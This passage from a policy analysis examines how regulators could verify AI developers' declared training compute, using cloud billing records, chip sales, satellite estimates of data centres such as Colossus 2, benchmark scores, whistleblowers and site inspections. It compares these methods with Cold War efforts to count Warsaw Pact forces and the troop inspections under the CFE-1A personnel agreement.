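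The hardware-based method is the one behind the earlier example of 10,000 chips running for 90 days:

training compute ≈ chips × time × peak speed × utilisation.

A chip's peak speed is typically about twice as high with 8-bit numbers as with the more precise 16-bit ones, so the checker has to know which number format the run used. If a developer used several formats and nobody can separate them, Erben and colleagues recommend using the peak speed of the shortest, which may overstate the total but will not understate it. They put utilisation in language-model training at between 20% and 60%.

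They prefer the hardware-based figure for regulation. It does not require the developer to reveal the model's design or the size of its dataset, and it includes everything the chips did, however unusual the training method. But it is a single total, so if the counting rule excludes some activity, the chip logs may not show how much to subtract. The logs also omit any work the developer had done on another company's machines. The parameter-based figure can be broken down by activity, but only if the developer explains each stage of training.

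### The test on Llama 3.1 405B

Developers seldom publish their training compute, so the best worked example is a model from 2024. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters. Erben and colleagues give its training compute by the simple formula as 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which implies about 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

They also report a more detailed calculation, which comes to 4.06 × 10²⁵. The simple formula leaves out some of the computation that relates the tokens in a passage to each other, and this computation grows with the length of the passage. Meta trained the model mainly on passages of about 8,000 tokens, but used passages of 131,000 tokens for about 5% of the training. The two results differ by about 6%. This is good evidence that the simple formula works, but not that the declared inputs are true, because both calculations start from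 the same model and tokens.

The checker has to use the hardware for an independent comparison. Meta used 16,384 of Nvidia's H100 chips, each with a peak speed close to 10¹⁵ FLOP per second in the 16-bit format. At 40% utilisation, these chips would need about 67 days to perform the declared 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, compared with 45 days at 60% and 134 days at 20%. Large training runs usually last two to four months, so the declared total is at least possible for a cluster of that size.

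However, if the checker knows only the number of chips and assumes the usual ranges for duration and utilisation, any total from 1.7 × 10²⁵ to 1.0 × 10²⁶ is possible. To narrow this range, it needs the actual running time and utilisation from the developer's logs.

Suppose that the logs record 30 million chip-hours at 40% utilisation. (These two inputs are invented, to complete the example.) An hour has 3,600 seconds, so the hardware-based total is

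30 million × 3,600 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 ≈ 4.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

This is about 14% above the parameter-based figure. Long passages account for part of the gap, and rounding or repeated work could explain the rest. Chips failed about every three hours while Meta trained Llama 3, but Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that these failures reduced utilisation by only 1%.

Engineers often calculate utilisation from the model itself. They multiply the tokens processed per second by the operations needed for each token, then divide by the peak speed of all the chips. If the developer puts that percentage into the hardware formula, the number of chips and their peak speed cancel out, leaving six times the parameters times the tokens, which is the formula the checker wanted to test. The two figures then agree by construction, just as the Afghan payroll agreed with the strength report because both came from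 one roster.

A checker should ask how the developer measured utilisation and request the logs used to calculate the declared percentage. It could also replace that percentage with a range from comparable training runs, which would make the estimate less precise but more independent of the developer.

### How large a gap should worry the checker

Erben and colleagues cite research in which the two methods typically agree to within a factor of two, even when outsiders have to guess some of the inputs. They would treat a gap of more than a factor of ten as implausible and as evidence that the developer has broken the reporting rules.

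A tenfold gap between the two figures is a sensible point at which to make an accusation, but a checker should start asking questions well before that. Suppose a developer declares 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP by one method and 6 × 10²⁵ by the other. The figures differ by a factor of 7.5, so a checker that waited for a factor of ten would let them pass, even though the larger is six times the European threshold. Any gap above a factor of two deserves a written explanation, and near the threshold even a smaller gap does. For example, 8 × 10²⁴ and 1.5 × 10²⁵ could both be honest estimates, but only the larger would oblige the developer to notify.

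An innocent cause often leaves a recognisable gap between the two figures. If the developer and the checker assumed different number formats, the figures may differ by a factor of almost exactly two. If somebody counted all the parameters of a mixture-of-experts model, the parameter-based figure will be too high by the ratio of total to active parameters. The figures may also differ because only one includes fine-tuning. The checker can write to the developer to rule out these causes before it alleges anything.

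The AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to document the computing used, the training time and the known or estimated energy consumption. The European Commission has the legal power to request these records and further documents. The energy figure allows a third estimate of the compute, but it still comes from the developer unless someone else holds the meter readings.

Deciding how much detail to demand is harder. In a cluster of 100,000 chips, some hardware fails roughly every half hour. Erben and colleagues think logs for every chip would be unwieldy, and suggest that regulators accept average participation, average utilisation and total running time instead. This would save both sides much work, but three summary figures are much easier to invent than months of logs from thousands of chips, with all their failures and restarts. A reasonable compromise would be to accept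 the summary figures by default and ask for the complete logs of a few days that the checker picks afterwards.

### A false declaration that passes

The concordance test compares declared inputs with each other, so a developer can defeat it by changing them together. The table starts from the Llama example, including the invented chip-hours and utilisation, and adds two imaginary false declarations. It is not a claim about Meta's conduct.

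| | True figures | Tokens and chip-hours halved | Tokens and utilisation halved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training tokens | 15.6 trillion | 7.8 trillion | 7.8 trillion |
| Chip-hours | 30 million | 15 million | 30 million |
| Utilisation | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| Parameter-based total (FLOP) | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 1.9 × 10²⁵ | 1.9 × 10²⁵ |
| Hardware-based total (FLOP) | 4.3 × 10²⁵ | 2.2 × 10²⁵ | 2.2 × 10²⁵ |
| Gap between the totals | 14% | 14% | 14% |

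The gap stays at 14% in every column. Each formula multiplies its inputs, so halving one input in each formula halves both results and leaves their ratio unchanged. The same is true of any other factor. If the developer divided the tokens and the chip-hours by five, both totals would fall below 10²⁵ and would still match.

The declaration in the last column is more dangerous. Its chip-hours are true, so an invoice from the company that rents out the chips would confirm them. The developer has lied only about the tokens and the utilisation, which are hard for an outsider to observe. A utilisation of 20% is low but still within the usual range.

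That range does limit how much compute a developer can hide. Suppose the checker has confirmed the chip-hours and won't accept a utilisation below 20% without an explanation. A developer that achieved 40% can then hide half of its compute, and one that achieved 60% can hide two thirds. In the Llama example, getting below the European threshold would mean declaring a utilisation of about 9%, which should prompt questions. But for a model with a true total of 1.9 × 10²⁵, halving the declared utilisation would be enough to get below the threshold.

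Erben and colleagues acknowledge that the method cannot detect fraudulent reporting, since a direct check would need access to the hardware, but they argue that under-reporting becomes harder with each additional approach the regulator compares. The same seems true of documents. A developer that halves its reported token count also has to alter the description of its dataset, the training schedule and the dates on saved copies of the model. More employees have to know about the lie, and any of them might report it. But a checker with only documents can't prove that a consistent set is genuine without re-running part of the training.

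### DeepSeek-V3 and the chips outside the run

DeepSeek declared a cost of under $6 million for V3, the narrow figure that Casper and colleagues criticise. According to Erben and colleagues, it trained the model on a cluster of 2,048 H800 chips. A checker can test whether that cost is consistent with a cluster of that size.

If one chip costs $2 an hour to rent, $6 million buys at most 3 million chip-hours, which 2,048 chips can deliver in about 61 days. That is an ordinary length for a training run. If the H800 has the same peak speed as the H100, the run comes to about 4.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP at 40% utilisation, and to between 2.2 × 10²⁴ and 6.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP over the usual range of utilisation. All these totals are below the European threshold.

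The number format could change that, because if the chips did all their work with 8-bit numbers, the peak speed would double and the top of the range would rise to 1.3 × 10²⁵, which is over the threshold. The checker would therefore ask for the format first, and then for the number of active parameters and training tokens to complete the test. For 4.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, the product of those two numbers should be about 7 × 10²³, for instance 50 billion active parameters and 14 trillion tokens.

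If the answers are close, the declared cost is plausible for that one run, but they would not show how many chips DeepSeek owns. The hardware formula includes only the chips used in the run, so a company with 50,000 chips could declare the same run as a company with 2,048. The run also would not account for everything the declared cluster did. A cluster of 2,048 chips provides almost 18 million chip-hours a year, and the run used at most 3 million.

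Meta announced that it was acquiring 350,000 H100 chips, as Erben and colleagues note, and the public figure for its Llama run is 16,384. Confirming every detail of that run would account for less than 5% of the chips.

To test a compute inventory with documents, a checker needs a ledger of chip-hours for the whole company. One side would show the number of chips multiplied by the hours in the period. The other would list the hours spent on each training run, on experiments, on user requests and on rental to customers, plus idle hours. A developer hiding a training run would have to enter its hours under another heading, and the checker could then ask for the records behind any entry that looked too large.

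But the developer also supplies the number of chips on the first side of the ledger. If it left out an entire data centre, both the chips and the work they did would be missing, and the two sides would still balance.

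## Comparing a figure with evidence from outside

If a party leaves a data centre or a brigade out of all its own records, only evidence from outside can reveal it. The prospect of such evidence can also affect what a party declares. The Warsaw Pact's defence ministers met in Warsaw in July 1988 to discuss what should go into the Pact's count of its own forces and NATO's, which it published six months later.

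### The ministers' case for exact figures

The Soviet minister, Dmitri Yazov, told his colleagues that the figures had to be exact, according to the *Summary of Discussion among Defense Ministers at the Political Consultative Committee Meeting*, a record from the East German military archives. He said that "we can no longer hide anything" and that the other side already knew the Pact's numbers to within about 10,000 men and 1,000 tanks. If the Pact published less than it had, Western intelligence would notice and accuse it of lying before the whole world, and if it published more, on-site checks would expose the deception.

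No Western government could veto the Pact's figures, so Yazov's argument is good evidence that a party may declare more carefully because it expects wrong figures to be caught. In private, he put the Pact's lead at about 30,000 tanks and its artillery advantage at about 1.2 to 1. The table published in January 1989 gave 28,780 and 1.25 to 1. He may have been reading from a draft of that table, but on these points the ministers published roughly the figures they had discussed among themselves.

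Still, this was one meeting, and the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, was a reformer who wanted an arms agreement. Western agencies were also watching the Pact in 1976, when the East presented totals in Vienna far below the American estimate. Fear of exposure did not produce an agreed figure then. It probably mattered more in 1988 because the ministers also expected inspectors.

Even with exact figures, the ministers kept some freedom. General Anatoly Gribkov reminded them that they would publish totals, not figures for each country or theatre of war, which gave outsiders less to check. The Polish minister, Florian Siwicki, wanted the propaganda machine ready before publication.

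Yazov also seems to have overrated Western intelligence. Four months later, NATO's estimate of the Pact's armies was about 830,000 men higher than the Pact's own figure, and different definitions probably explained only part of the gap. The ministers were constrained by what they believed the West knew. A checking body can benefit from being overrated in this way, but only until the reporting party learns how large the checker's errors are.

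### How Western agencies estimated troop numbers

Bird and Bird explain in *CIA Analysis of the Warsaw Pact Forces* that, from 1963, satellite photographs allowed Western analysts to confirm that most Soviet divisions existed. But a photograph of a barracks does not show how many men sleep there. To estimate the number of men, analysts used classified Soviet documents from Oleg Penkovsky, a colonel who spied for the West until his arrest in 1962. They also used the accounts of defectors, few of whom knew much beyond their own small units.

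In a joint study, the CIA and its military counterpart, the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), combined these sources and concluded that the Soviet army had between 115 and 135 divisions in early 1963, of which between 22 and 45 were skeleton divisions with few troops. Earlier estimates had included another 125 divisions that the Soviets could supposedly mobilise within 30 days, but the agencies found no basis for them.

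Ten years later the same agencies corrected an error in the opposite direction. Their *Revised CIA/DIA Estimates of Warsaw Pact Manpower in the NATO Guidelines Area* (1973) added 80% to the figure for air forces in East Germany, Poland and Czechoslovakia, the countries at issue in the Vienna talks.

| Air force personnel in the area | Previous estimate | December 1973 |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet | 56,500 | 60,100 |
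| East German | 12,000 | 38,300 |
| Polish | 25,000 | 60,500 |
| Czechoslovak | 18,000 | 42,900 |
| Total, rounded | 112,000 | 202,000 |

Analysts had believed the Pact could run large air forces with very few support staff, but new information showed otherwise. Some of the increase in the air force estimate came from the agencies moving East German air defence troops out of the ground forces category, which lowered the estimate for the East German army by about 10,000 men.

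The estimate for all troops in the area rose by only 9%, from 1,040,000 to 1,130,000. A checker who looked at just the total would have thought it fairly reliable, although one of its parts had been too low by almost half. West Germany had recently estimated the air forces at 180,000. That estimate supports the new figure to the extent that the West Germans had evidence of their own.

The CIA and DIA were confident that their totals were within 15% of the truth. The margin was 10% for combat units and 25% for ministries, schools and medical services. Fifteen per cent of 1,130,000 is about 170,000 men, slightly more than the difference between the Eastern and American totals in Vienna in 1976. If the margin had not narrowed by then, the American estimate alone could not show that the Eastern figure was false.

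A later revision concerned how analysts inferred troop numbers from the number of units. Soviet divisions in Central Europe had been adding subunits, and analysts assumed that the number of soldiers was rising in proportion. Direct evidence on manning then showed that at least part of the expansion had added no soldiers. CIA's *Assessed Manpower of Warsaw Pact Forces in the NATO Guidelines Area, 1983* (1984) therefore cut the estimate for those divisions by 11,800. It also warned that analysts might be counting some rear-service troops twice, and it reported more uncertainty than the year before, even though the evidence had improved.

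### Six outside sources on AI compute

Outsiders who estimate AI compute have the same difficulty, because they can see a building more easily than the chips inside it or the work those chips do. Six kinds of evidence are available, at least in principle.

| Source | What it measures | Who controls it | Can it reveal an undeclared site? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud billing and usage records | Chips rented, and for how long | The cloud company | No, but it can reveal an undeclared run on rented chips |
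| Identity checks on large customers | Who rents the chips | The cloud company | No, but it can reveal an unknown developer |
| Chip sales | Chips delivered to each buyer | Chip makers and dealers | It can show that chips are missing, but not where they are |
| Satellite images and power supply | The size of a site | Satellite firms, permit offices, utilities | Yes, if the site is large |
| Benchmark scores | Very roughly, the compute behind a released model | The checker, if it can use the model | No, but it can point to an undeclared run |
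| Whistleblowers | Whatever the employee knows | The employee | Yes |

### Billing records and customer checks

Many developers rent their chips from a cloud company such as Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure or Google Cloud. To bill correctly, the cloud company has to record how many chips each customer used and for how long. Erben and colleagues suggest that regulators could use these records to check a declared training run. A customer that had tens of thousands of chips on a fast shared network for several weeks very likely trained a large model.

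Applying the hardware-based formula to the rental records gives only an upper limit on the run's compute, because the customer may have used part of the rental time for experiments or for answering users' requests. Data on the traffic between chips would narrow the estimate. A developer could also split a run between several cloud companies, so that each company's records would cover only part of it.

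One large compute bill is already public. *Colossus 1* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI computing, reports that the developer Anthropic agreed in May 2026 to use all the capacity of the Colossus 1 data centre in Memphis, Tennessee. Elon Musk's company SpaceX owns the data centre and disclosed the price when it applied to sell shares to the public. According to The Decoder's *SpaceX IPO filing shows billions in AI losses*, Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month, and the deal also covers a second site, Colossus 2.

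A checker can't turn that bill into a number of chips without knowing the hourly price. At an assumed $2 an hour for the equivalent of one H100 chip, $1.25 billion would rent about 860,000 for a month, but at $4 it would rent only 430,000. Colossus 1 holds the equivalent of about 276,000. The usage records behind the bill would show the actual number, and SpaceX has its own copy. Because SpaceX develops AI models that compete with Anthropic's, it has little reason to help Anthropic conceal anything, though it may have a reason to make trouble for a rival.

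For a European checker, the difficulty is mostly legal. About 75% of data centres are outside Europe, so the Commission would need other governments' help or would have to enforce EU law abroad. Erben and colleagues propose a voluntary version, in which developers ask their cloud company for the data and submit it as proof. This would test whether a declared run is correct, but it would do little to show whether every run was declared, because a developer would be unlikely to request the records of a run it was hiding.

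A rule could require cloud companies to identify anyone who rents more than a set amount of compute, much as banks must already identify their customers to prevent money laundering. The companies could also ask who ultimately owns the customer and what the computing is for. A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, required a basic version of this for foreign customers who trained highly capable models. These identity checks would not measure FLOP, but they could show a regulator that a company it had never heard of was renting 20,000 chips. A customer could evade them by using several companies to rent smaller amounts, unless the cloud firms compared their customer lists.

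### Chips sold and chips found

Few companies make advanced AI chips, so a checker can compare the total in their sales records with the total that developers declare. If a maker has delivered 100,000 chips to a company whose declared sites hold 60,000, the company has to explain the other 40,000. They may be in a warehouse, held for a new building, or resold. Erben and colleagues suggest requiring chip sellers to disclose large transactions, but note that only a minority of sellers are in the EU.

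The comparison is still rough at world scale. Epoch AI's *Methodology* estimates that its database of data centres covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity on 3 December 2026 (90% confidence interval: 30% to 79%), measured against its own estimate of chip sales. The rest is not necessarily secret, since the database concentrates on large, recent sites and mostly on the United States. But while between 21% and 70% of capacity is missing from the database, subtracting the known sites from total sales does not show how much is hidden.

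The calculation is easier for a single company because it makes fewer purchases and its sites are better known. The chipmaker's invoices are independent of the developer unless the developer designs its own chips, as Google does. In that case, the checker has to go to the factory that manufactures the chips.

### What satellites and power supplies show

Large data centres produce so much heat that their cooling equipment usually stands outside, on the roof or around the walls. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* gives this as the main reason outsiders can find them. Rows of diesel generators and an electrical substation help distinguish data centres from warehouses.

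Epoch AI counts the cooling units in high-resolution images, measures their fans, and uses the specifications of hundreds of commercial products to estimate how much heat the units can remove. It then uses this estimate to calculate the site's IT power, the electricity available to the computers themselves. It checks the result against building permits, air-quality permits for generators, company statements and sometimes drone footage.

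Analysts saw seven cooling towers at a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, each with two fans 5.5 metres across, and calculated a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW. The water flow in a permit document implied almost exactly the same figure. Such close agreement is unusual. Epoch AI expects its estimate of a site's IT power to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value 80% of the time.

Misidentifying equipment can cause a much larger error. When analysts mistook the air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for evaporative cooling towers, their model gave 1.5 GW, far too much for a building of that size. Amazon's standard data centre has no obvious fans outside, yet it can house tens of thousands of the company's own AI chips. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* adds that Epoch AI's published method does not describe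 in detail how to analyse the images, so another analyst can't easily repeat that step.

Power is also a poor guide to compute unless the checker knows which chips are installed. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia has 170 MW of IT power and computing capacity equal to 81,000 H100s. Those figures are 18% of the power but only 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, the largest AI data centre, because Huawei's chips do less work per unit of electricity. A checker who assumed the same chips at both sites would overstate Horinger's compute by a factor of about 2.5.

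Grid records can miss a site altogether. Colossus 2 had no supply from the local utility, according to Cleanview, a company that sells energy data. In mid-May 2026 it ran on gas turbines across the state border in Mississippi, and satellite images showed about 59 of them, with a capacity of 1.3 GW. Permits can also mislead a checker, because they may list equipment that isn't there. Mississippi had issued one in March for 41 permanent generators, none of which had been installed.

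### The gigawatt claim at Colossus 2

Outside evidence also contradicted the operator's claim about the capacity of Colossus 2. Komersant's *Musk's company is the first in the world to exceed the 1 GW threshold* reported that in mid-January 2026 Musk announced that it was the first gigawatt-scale cluster for AI training and would reach 1.5 GW by April. Epoch AI then published a satellite image of the site. Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity* reported that the cooling equipment could support only about 350 MW.

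Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) now puts the site's IT power in that month at 239 MW. Musk may have meant the power of the whole facility, which also includes cooling and electrical losses. Epoch AI usually adds 40% for these, which would bring the total to about 335 MW, still only a third of the claim.

SpaceX, which took over Musk's AI company xAI, later gave figures close to the outsiders' in its share-offering documents. The documents described a first cluster of about 110,000 processors with 210 MW of "compute power". Epoch AI believes this was the only cluster operating at the site in January, and that a second of the same size followed by April. A company has strong legal reasons to be accurate in share-offering documents, probably stronger than in a social media post.

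Musk made his claim to the public, not to a regulator, and gave no counting rule. He may have been describing capacity under construction. Epoch AI estimates that capacity was 490 MW in early April, against the 1.5 GW he had forecast for then, and 946 MW in mid-June. The January figure was therefore roughly true five months later, and a checker still gathering evidence in June might have confirmed it. Any declaration of capacity needs a date and a rule about whether unfinished equipment counts.

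The images worked well here because the claim was too high, and a gigawatt of chips can't run without enough cooling. An understated inventory is harder to expose, since a developer with cooling for 400 MW can declare 200 MW and say that half the hall is still empty. As with the Soviet divisions, the capacity may have been created before it was filled. The checker would have to look for other signs of use, such as turbines running at full load or heat in thermal images.

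### From a site's power to a 90-day run

The same site can be used to estimate how much training an outsider could attribute to a declared data centre. The inputs below are Epoch AI's figures for June 2026 and the company's own figures for its first cluster.

1. The cooling equipment could support about 850 MW of IT power.
2. The first cluster used 210 MW for 110,000 processors, or 1.91 kW each, including their share of the server. Epoch AI adds 14% for other computing equipment, which makes 2.18 kW.
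3. Dividing 850 MW by 2.18 kW gives about 390,000 processors.
4. Epoch AI puts the whole site at 2.20 × 10²¹ operations per second in the 8-bit format. The company's documents describe at least 440,000 processors in all, so each performs about 5.0 × 10¹⁵.
5. Ninety days are 7.776 million seconds.

390,000 × 5.0 × 10¹⁵ × 7.776 million ≈ 1.5 × 10²⁸ FLOP.

The number of processors in step 3 is 11% below the company's 440,000, which is close for an estimate that starts from fans. But the power per processor came from the company, so the two figures are not fully independent.

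The result is a theoretical ceiling, because it assumes every chip runs at peak speed for the whole period. At 60% utilisation, the top of the usual range for language models, the total falls to 9 × 10²⁷. It would be about half that if the run used 16-bit numbers. If the figure for the site's power were off by up to a factor of 1.4, the ceiling could be anywhere from 1.1 × 10²⁸ to 2.1 × 10²⁸.

Even the lowest of these totals is hundreds of times the European threshold, so the site could train a model that its developer would have to report. The estimate can't confirm the size of any particular run. If a developer declared 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP for a model trained there, that run would account for about 3% of the ceiling. The rest might have been used for a larger model or users' requests, or not used at all. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic, the coding company Cursor and SpaceX's own AI division share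 the site.

This limits the value of power estimates for checking a training total. They can show that a declared run was too large for the site, but a threshold gives developers a reason to understate. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues make a similar argument about everything a state can observe without the other side's cooperation. They argue that satellites and intelligence show the broad pattern of investment in chips and power but do not reliably show what the chips computed.

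### How small a hidden site could be

A hidden data centre could be much smaller than Colossus 2. To reach 10²⁵ FLOP in 90 days at 40% utilisation, a developer needs about 3,200 H100 chips using 16-bit numbers. Epoch AI estimates that Colossus 1 uses 340 MW for the equivalent of 276,000 H100s, or about 1.2 kW each. At that rate, 3,200 H100s would draw roughly 4 MW.

Epoch AI acknowledges that it may overlook obscure sites, and that sites below 100 MW could together contain a significant amount of compute. A 4 MW cluster is one twenty-fifth of that size and could occupy part of an ordinary commercial data centre, where its cooling would not stand out. Sales records would not help much, because the cluster's 3,200 chips are less than 1% of Meta's H100 order.

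Training could also be spread over several buildings. Harack and colleagues start from the deliberately pessimistic assumption that developers will be able to do this with little loss of efficiency. Ten 4 MW clusters could then perform 10²⁶ FLOP in the same 90 days.

Regulators sometimes set reporting limits to cover only the largest machines. The revoked US order asked companies to report clusters with a peak speed above 10²⁰ FLOP per second. A cluster just below that limit could perform about 3.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days at 40% utilisation, 31 times the European threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. Such a limit would suit a regulator that wanted to find only the most advanced developers, which is the purpose Erben and colleagues recommend for compute thresholds. A checker that has to enforce the European threshold can't rely on satellites to show that nobody has left out a run.

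### Reading compute back from a model's scores

Scaling laws predict a model's error from its training compute. A checker could try to use them in reverse by testing a released model, estimating its error on unseen text, and inferring how much compute was used to train it. Erben and colleagues suggest this for spot checks on models that developers declare to be well below the threshold. The test needs no confidential information, and the developer does not control the result unless it has trained the model on the test questions.

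Small mistakes in judging a model's error lead to large mistakes in estimating its compute. Suppose, using an invented figure, that each doubling of compute lowers a model's error by 3%. A checker who misjudges the error by 3% then gets the compute wrong by a factor of two, and one who misjudges it by 10% is wrong by a factor of about eleven.

Better training methods add to the uncertainty, because a checker who compared a new model with models from two years earlier could overestimate its compute several times over. Distillation from a stronger model could have a similar effect, because the new model's scores partly reflect the compute used to train the stronger one. A surprisingly high score is therefore a reason to ask about training methods before alleging that the developer hid a run. The test also can't detect a model that nobody outside the company has used.

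### People who know

Employees can report things that photographs don't show, such as the purpose of a run, a second set of logs or the address of an unlisted building. A cloud company's technicians may know as much about a training run as the developer's engineers. EU law already protects people who report breaches of its rules, and the AI Act applies that protection to people who report breaches of the Act.

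Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, consider whistleblower programmes relatively simple and ready to use, but say their effectiveness is unclear because it depends on how many accomplices a violation needs and how loyal they are. If each person who knows about a hidden run has a 2% chance of reporting it, independently of the others, the chance that at least one person reports it is 64% when 50 people know and 98% when 200 do. These numbers are invented, and assuming independence is optimistic because colleagues who believe in a project, or fear retaliation, tend to stay silent together.

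One employee's report may also be mistaken or out of date, and it seldom contains a total. It is most useful for helping the checker decide where to look. Western agencies depended on human sources in much the same way, but could not count on having any. According to Bird and Bird, they had no important secret source on the Soviet military between Penkovsky's arrest in 1962 and the invasion of Czechoslovakia in 1968.

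Governments can also use their intelligence services to look for undeclared compute. Baker and colleagues point out that a state can do this without the other side's consent, but third parties find the results harder to verify. An independent checking body that receives a secret tip has a similar problem, because it can't publish that evidence and needs to find other evidence it can show.

### When the developer owns the cloud

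Billing records are valuable because the developer and the cloud company are different parties. Erben and colleagues concede that this advantage shrinks or disappears when both belong to the same group. Google, for example, designs its own AI chips, owns data centres and trains models in its Google DeepMind division. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* (2026) lists Google as the owner of the chips there, but marks Google DeepMind's use of them as speculative. Outsiders can estimate the size of the site fairly well without knowing which part of the company uses it or for what.

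The usual reply is that it is harder to make several independent sources match a false figure than one. Baker and colleagues apply this reasoning to verification as a whole, and propose separate layers of evidence so that if one fails, the others can still work. They treat satellite images and public information only as supplements to those layers.

The reply is convincing for a large data centre. To keep one out of its inventory, a company that owns its cloud would also need to account for the missing chips in the supplier's books, disguise the cooling equipment and generators, keep the site out of local permits, and rely on the silence of builders, electricians and technicians, most of whom work for someone else. At OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, Epoch AI had six estimates of each building's power, ranging from 139 to 190 MW and based on evidence such as company statements, cooling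 equipment and chips. To declare 60 MW for a building, an operator would have had to falsify the evidence behind nearly all of them.

A checker should find out where each source got its figure before counting it as separate evidence. Epoch AI's figure of 946 MW for Colossus 2 is essentially xAI's own power figures plus 14%. The cooling equipment supported about 850 MW and the turbines about 900 MW, so two kinds of physical evidence back up the figure. A news report that repeated the 946 MW would add no further evidence.

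Outside evidence is much weaker for detecting a hidden run inside a declared data centre. The chips are in the inventory, the supplier's invoices match, and the cooling equipment looks the same whatever the chips are computing. If the developer owns the cloud, it also keeps the usage records. The remaining evidence is the model's scores, if the developer releases the model, and the account of any employee who decides to talk.

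## Visiting bases and data centres to count

An inspector on site can see whether a barracks is occupied, or whether a data hall with cooling for 400 MW is half empty. How well a visit tests a declared figure depends on what the host must show and who chooses the site.

The 1990 Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE) limited tanks, artillery, armoured vehicles, combat aircraft and attack helicopters, and let its members inspect each other's bases. In July 1992, twenty-nine European and North American states added an agreement on personnel, CFE-1A, and used the treaty's inspections to check it.

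### Who counts as a soldier

CFE-1A covers military personnel based on land between the Atlantic and the Urals. The Federation of American Scientists' *Concluding Act of the Negotiation on Personnel Strength* reproduces the text, which lists eight categories of personnel. The first seven include only those who serve full-time.

1. Land forces, including the air defence units under their regional commands
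2. Air forces and air defence aviation, including long-range and transport aircraft units
3. Other air defence forces
4. Central headquarters and staffs
5. Centrally controlled units, including rear services
6. Naval units on land that hold tanks, artillery, similar equipment or combat aircraft
7. Any other unit that holds weapons of the kinds the CFE Treaty limits
8. Reservists on full-time duty for more than 90 days without a break

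The agreement leaves out organisations whose peacetime job is internal security, people serving under UN command, and troops who cross the area within seven days. According to the *Concluding Act of the Negotiation on Personnel Strength*, a summary by the European security organisation OSCE, the agreement also leaves out naval forces at sea.

A uniformed cook in a rear-service unit therefore counts, which settles one of the main disputes in the Vienna talks. But a state could try to lower its total by moving a regiment from the army to the interior ministry. Under CFE-1A, the regiment stays in the total for at least a year, and other states can ask for the information that justifies removing it. States also report how many people serve in their internal security forces in each region, so other states could see that number rise as the total fell.

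Each state set its own limit. It could lower the limit by telling the others, but had to give reasons and wait 42 days to raise it. If even one other state objected in that time, the higher limit did not take effect, and any state could call a conference to discuss it. However, no state could refuse another's declared number.

States send their troop numbers every December. Since the limits took effect in November 1995, they have had to give a figure for each brigade or regiment, along with its name, place in the chain of command and coordinates. They give only a total for central headquarters.

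The number they report is the authorised strength, meaning the number of posts a unit has in peacetime. The agreement says that this "will approximate" the number of people serving, without saying how closely. A brigade with 3,000 posts and 2,700 soldiers can honestly declare 3,000, so a visitor who counts 2,700 hasn't shown that the declaration is false.

Under CFE-1A, each state is responsible for its own information, and receipt of it "will not imply validation or acceptance". This clause removes the need to agree on numbers, which had blocked the Vienna talks. A government could receive a figure, disbelieve it and send inspectors. The agreement is politically but not legally binding, so a state that breaks it damages its relations with the others but does not break a treaty.

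### An inspection from briefing to report

The CFE Treaty provides for two relevant kinds of visit. Inspectors can visit a site on the host's declared list, or they can request a challenge inspection of an area outside the declared sites.

1. Before the tour, the host briefs the inspectors on how many people serve in each unit at the site that appeared in the latest exchange of data.
2. If a number differs from the declared one, the host has to explain the difference.
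3. The inspectors may enter the facilities that are open to inspection, including those used by other units on the site. If they ask, their escort must tell them whether a building is a barracks or a dining hall.
4. In their report, the inspectors record the host's numbers and explanations, and they may add written comments of their own on personnel strength.

In a challenge inspection, the escort gives the numbers only if the inspectors ask for them.

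CFE-1A does not require the host to line up the soldiers or open the payroll, so an inspector who is told that 2,700 people serve at a base compares that number with the beds and the seats in the dining hall. Beds for 2,800 would fit the claim, but beds for 1,200 would not unless many soldiers live in town, and a host would say that they do. An inspector can use this evidence to detect a base that is half the declared size, but would probably miss an error of 10%.

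The host's duty to explain a difference between the declared and observed numbers seems more useful than inspecting the beds. If the host says that 300 of its 3,000 soldiers are at a training ground, the inspectors can record this and look for those soldiers there on another visit. A general statement that numbers fluctuate gives the inspectors nothing to check, but they can say so in their written comments.

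Between July 1992 and March 1996, the United States led 116 CFE inspections of declared sites and 16 challenge inspections, according to a history hosted by the Federation of American Scientists. Only 38 of the 132 took place after November 1995, when states first had to give each other personnel numbers for every brigade. All these inspections also had to check weapons, the treaty's main subject. The few challenge inspections provided little evidence about whether any troops were missing from the lists altogether.

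The right to visit also depended on the host continuing to take part in the treaty, and inspectors could not override a decision to stop. According to a note on NTI's copy of the 1990 treaty, Russia announced in July 2007 that it would suspend its obligations after 150 days.

### Ceilings and declarations in November 1995

The same history compares the ceilings of 1992 with what six states declared when the limits took effect.

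| | Ceiling | Declared, November 1995 | Share of ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 250,000 | 107,166 | 43% |
| Germany | 345,000 | 293,889 | 85% |
| Turkey | 530,000 | 527,670 | 99.6% |
| Russia | 1,450,000 | 818,471 | 56% |
| Poland | 234,000 | 233,870 | 99.9% |
| Ukraine | 450,000 | 400,686 | 89% |

Every state that reported was under its limit. Armenia, Georgia and Belarus reported nothing, so nobody could say whether Belarus had kept to its ceiling of 100,000 troops.

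Russia would have had to hide more than 630,000 soldiers to exceed its limit. Even a poor check could rule that out, so Russia's compliance is well supported, although its exact figure isn't. Compliance is weak evidence that the agreement reduced troop numbers, because states had chosen high ceilings and the history attributes most of the cuts to causes outside the treaty. The total also excluded Russian soldiers east of the Urals.

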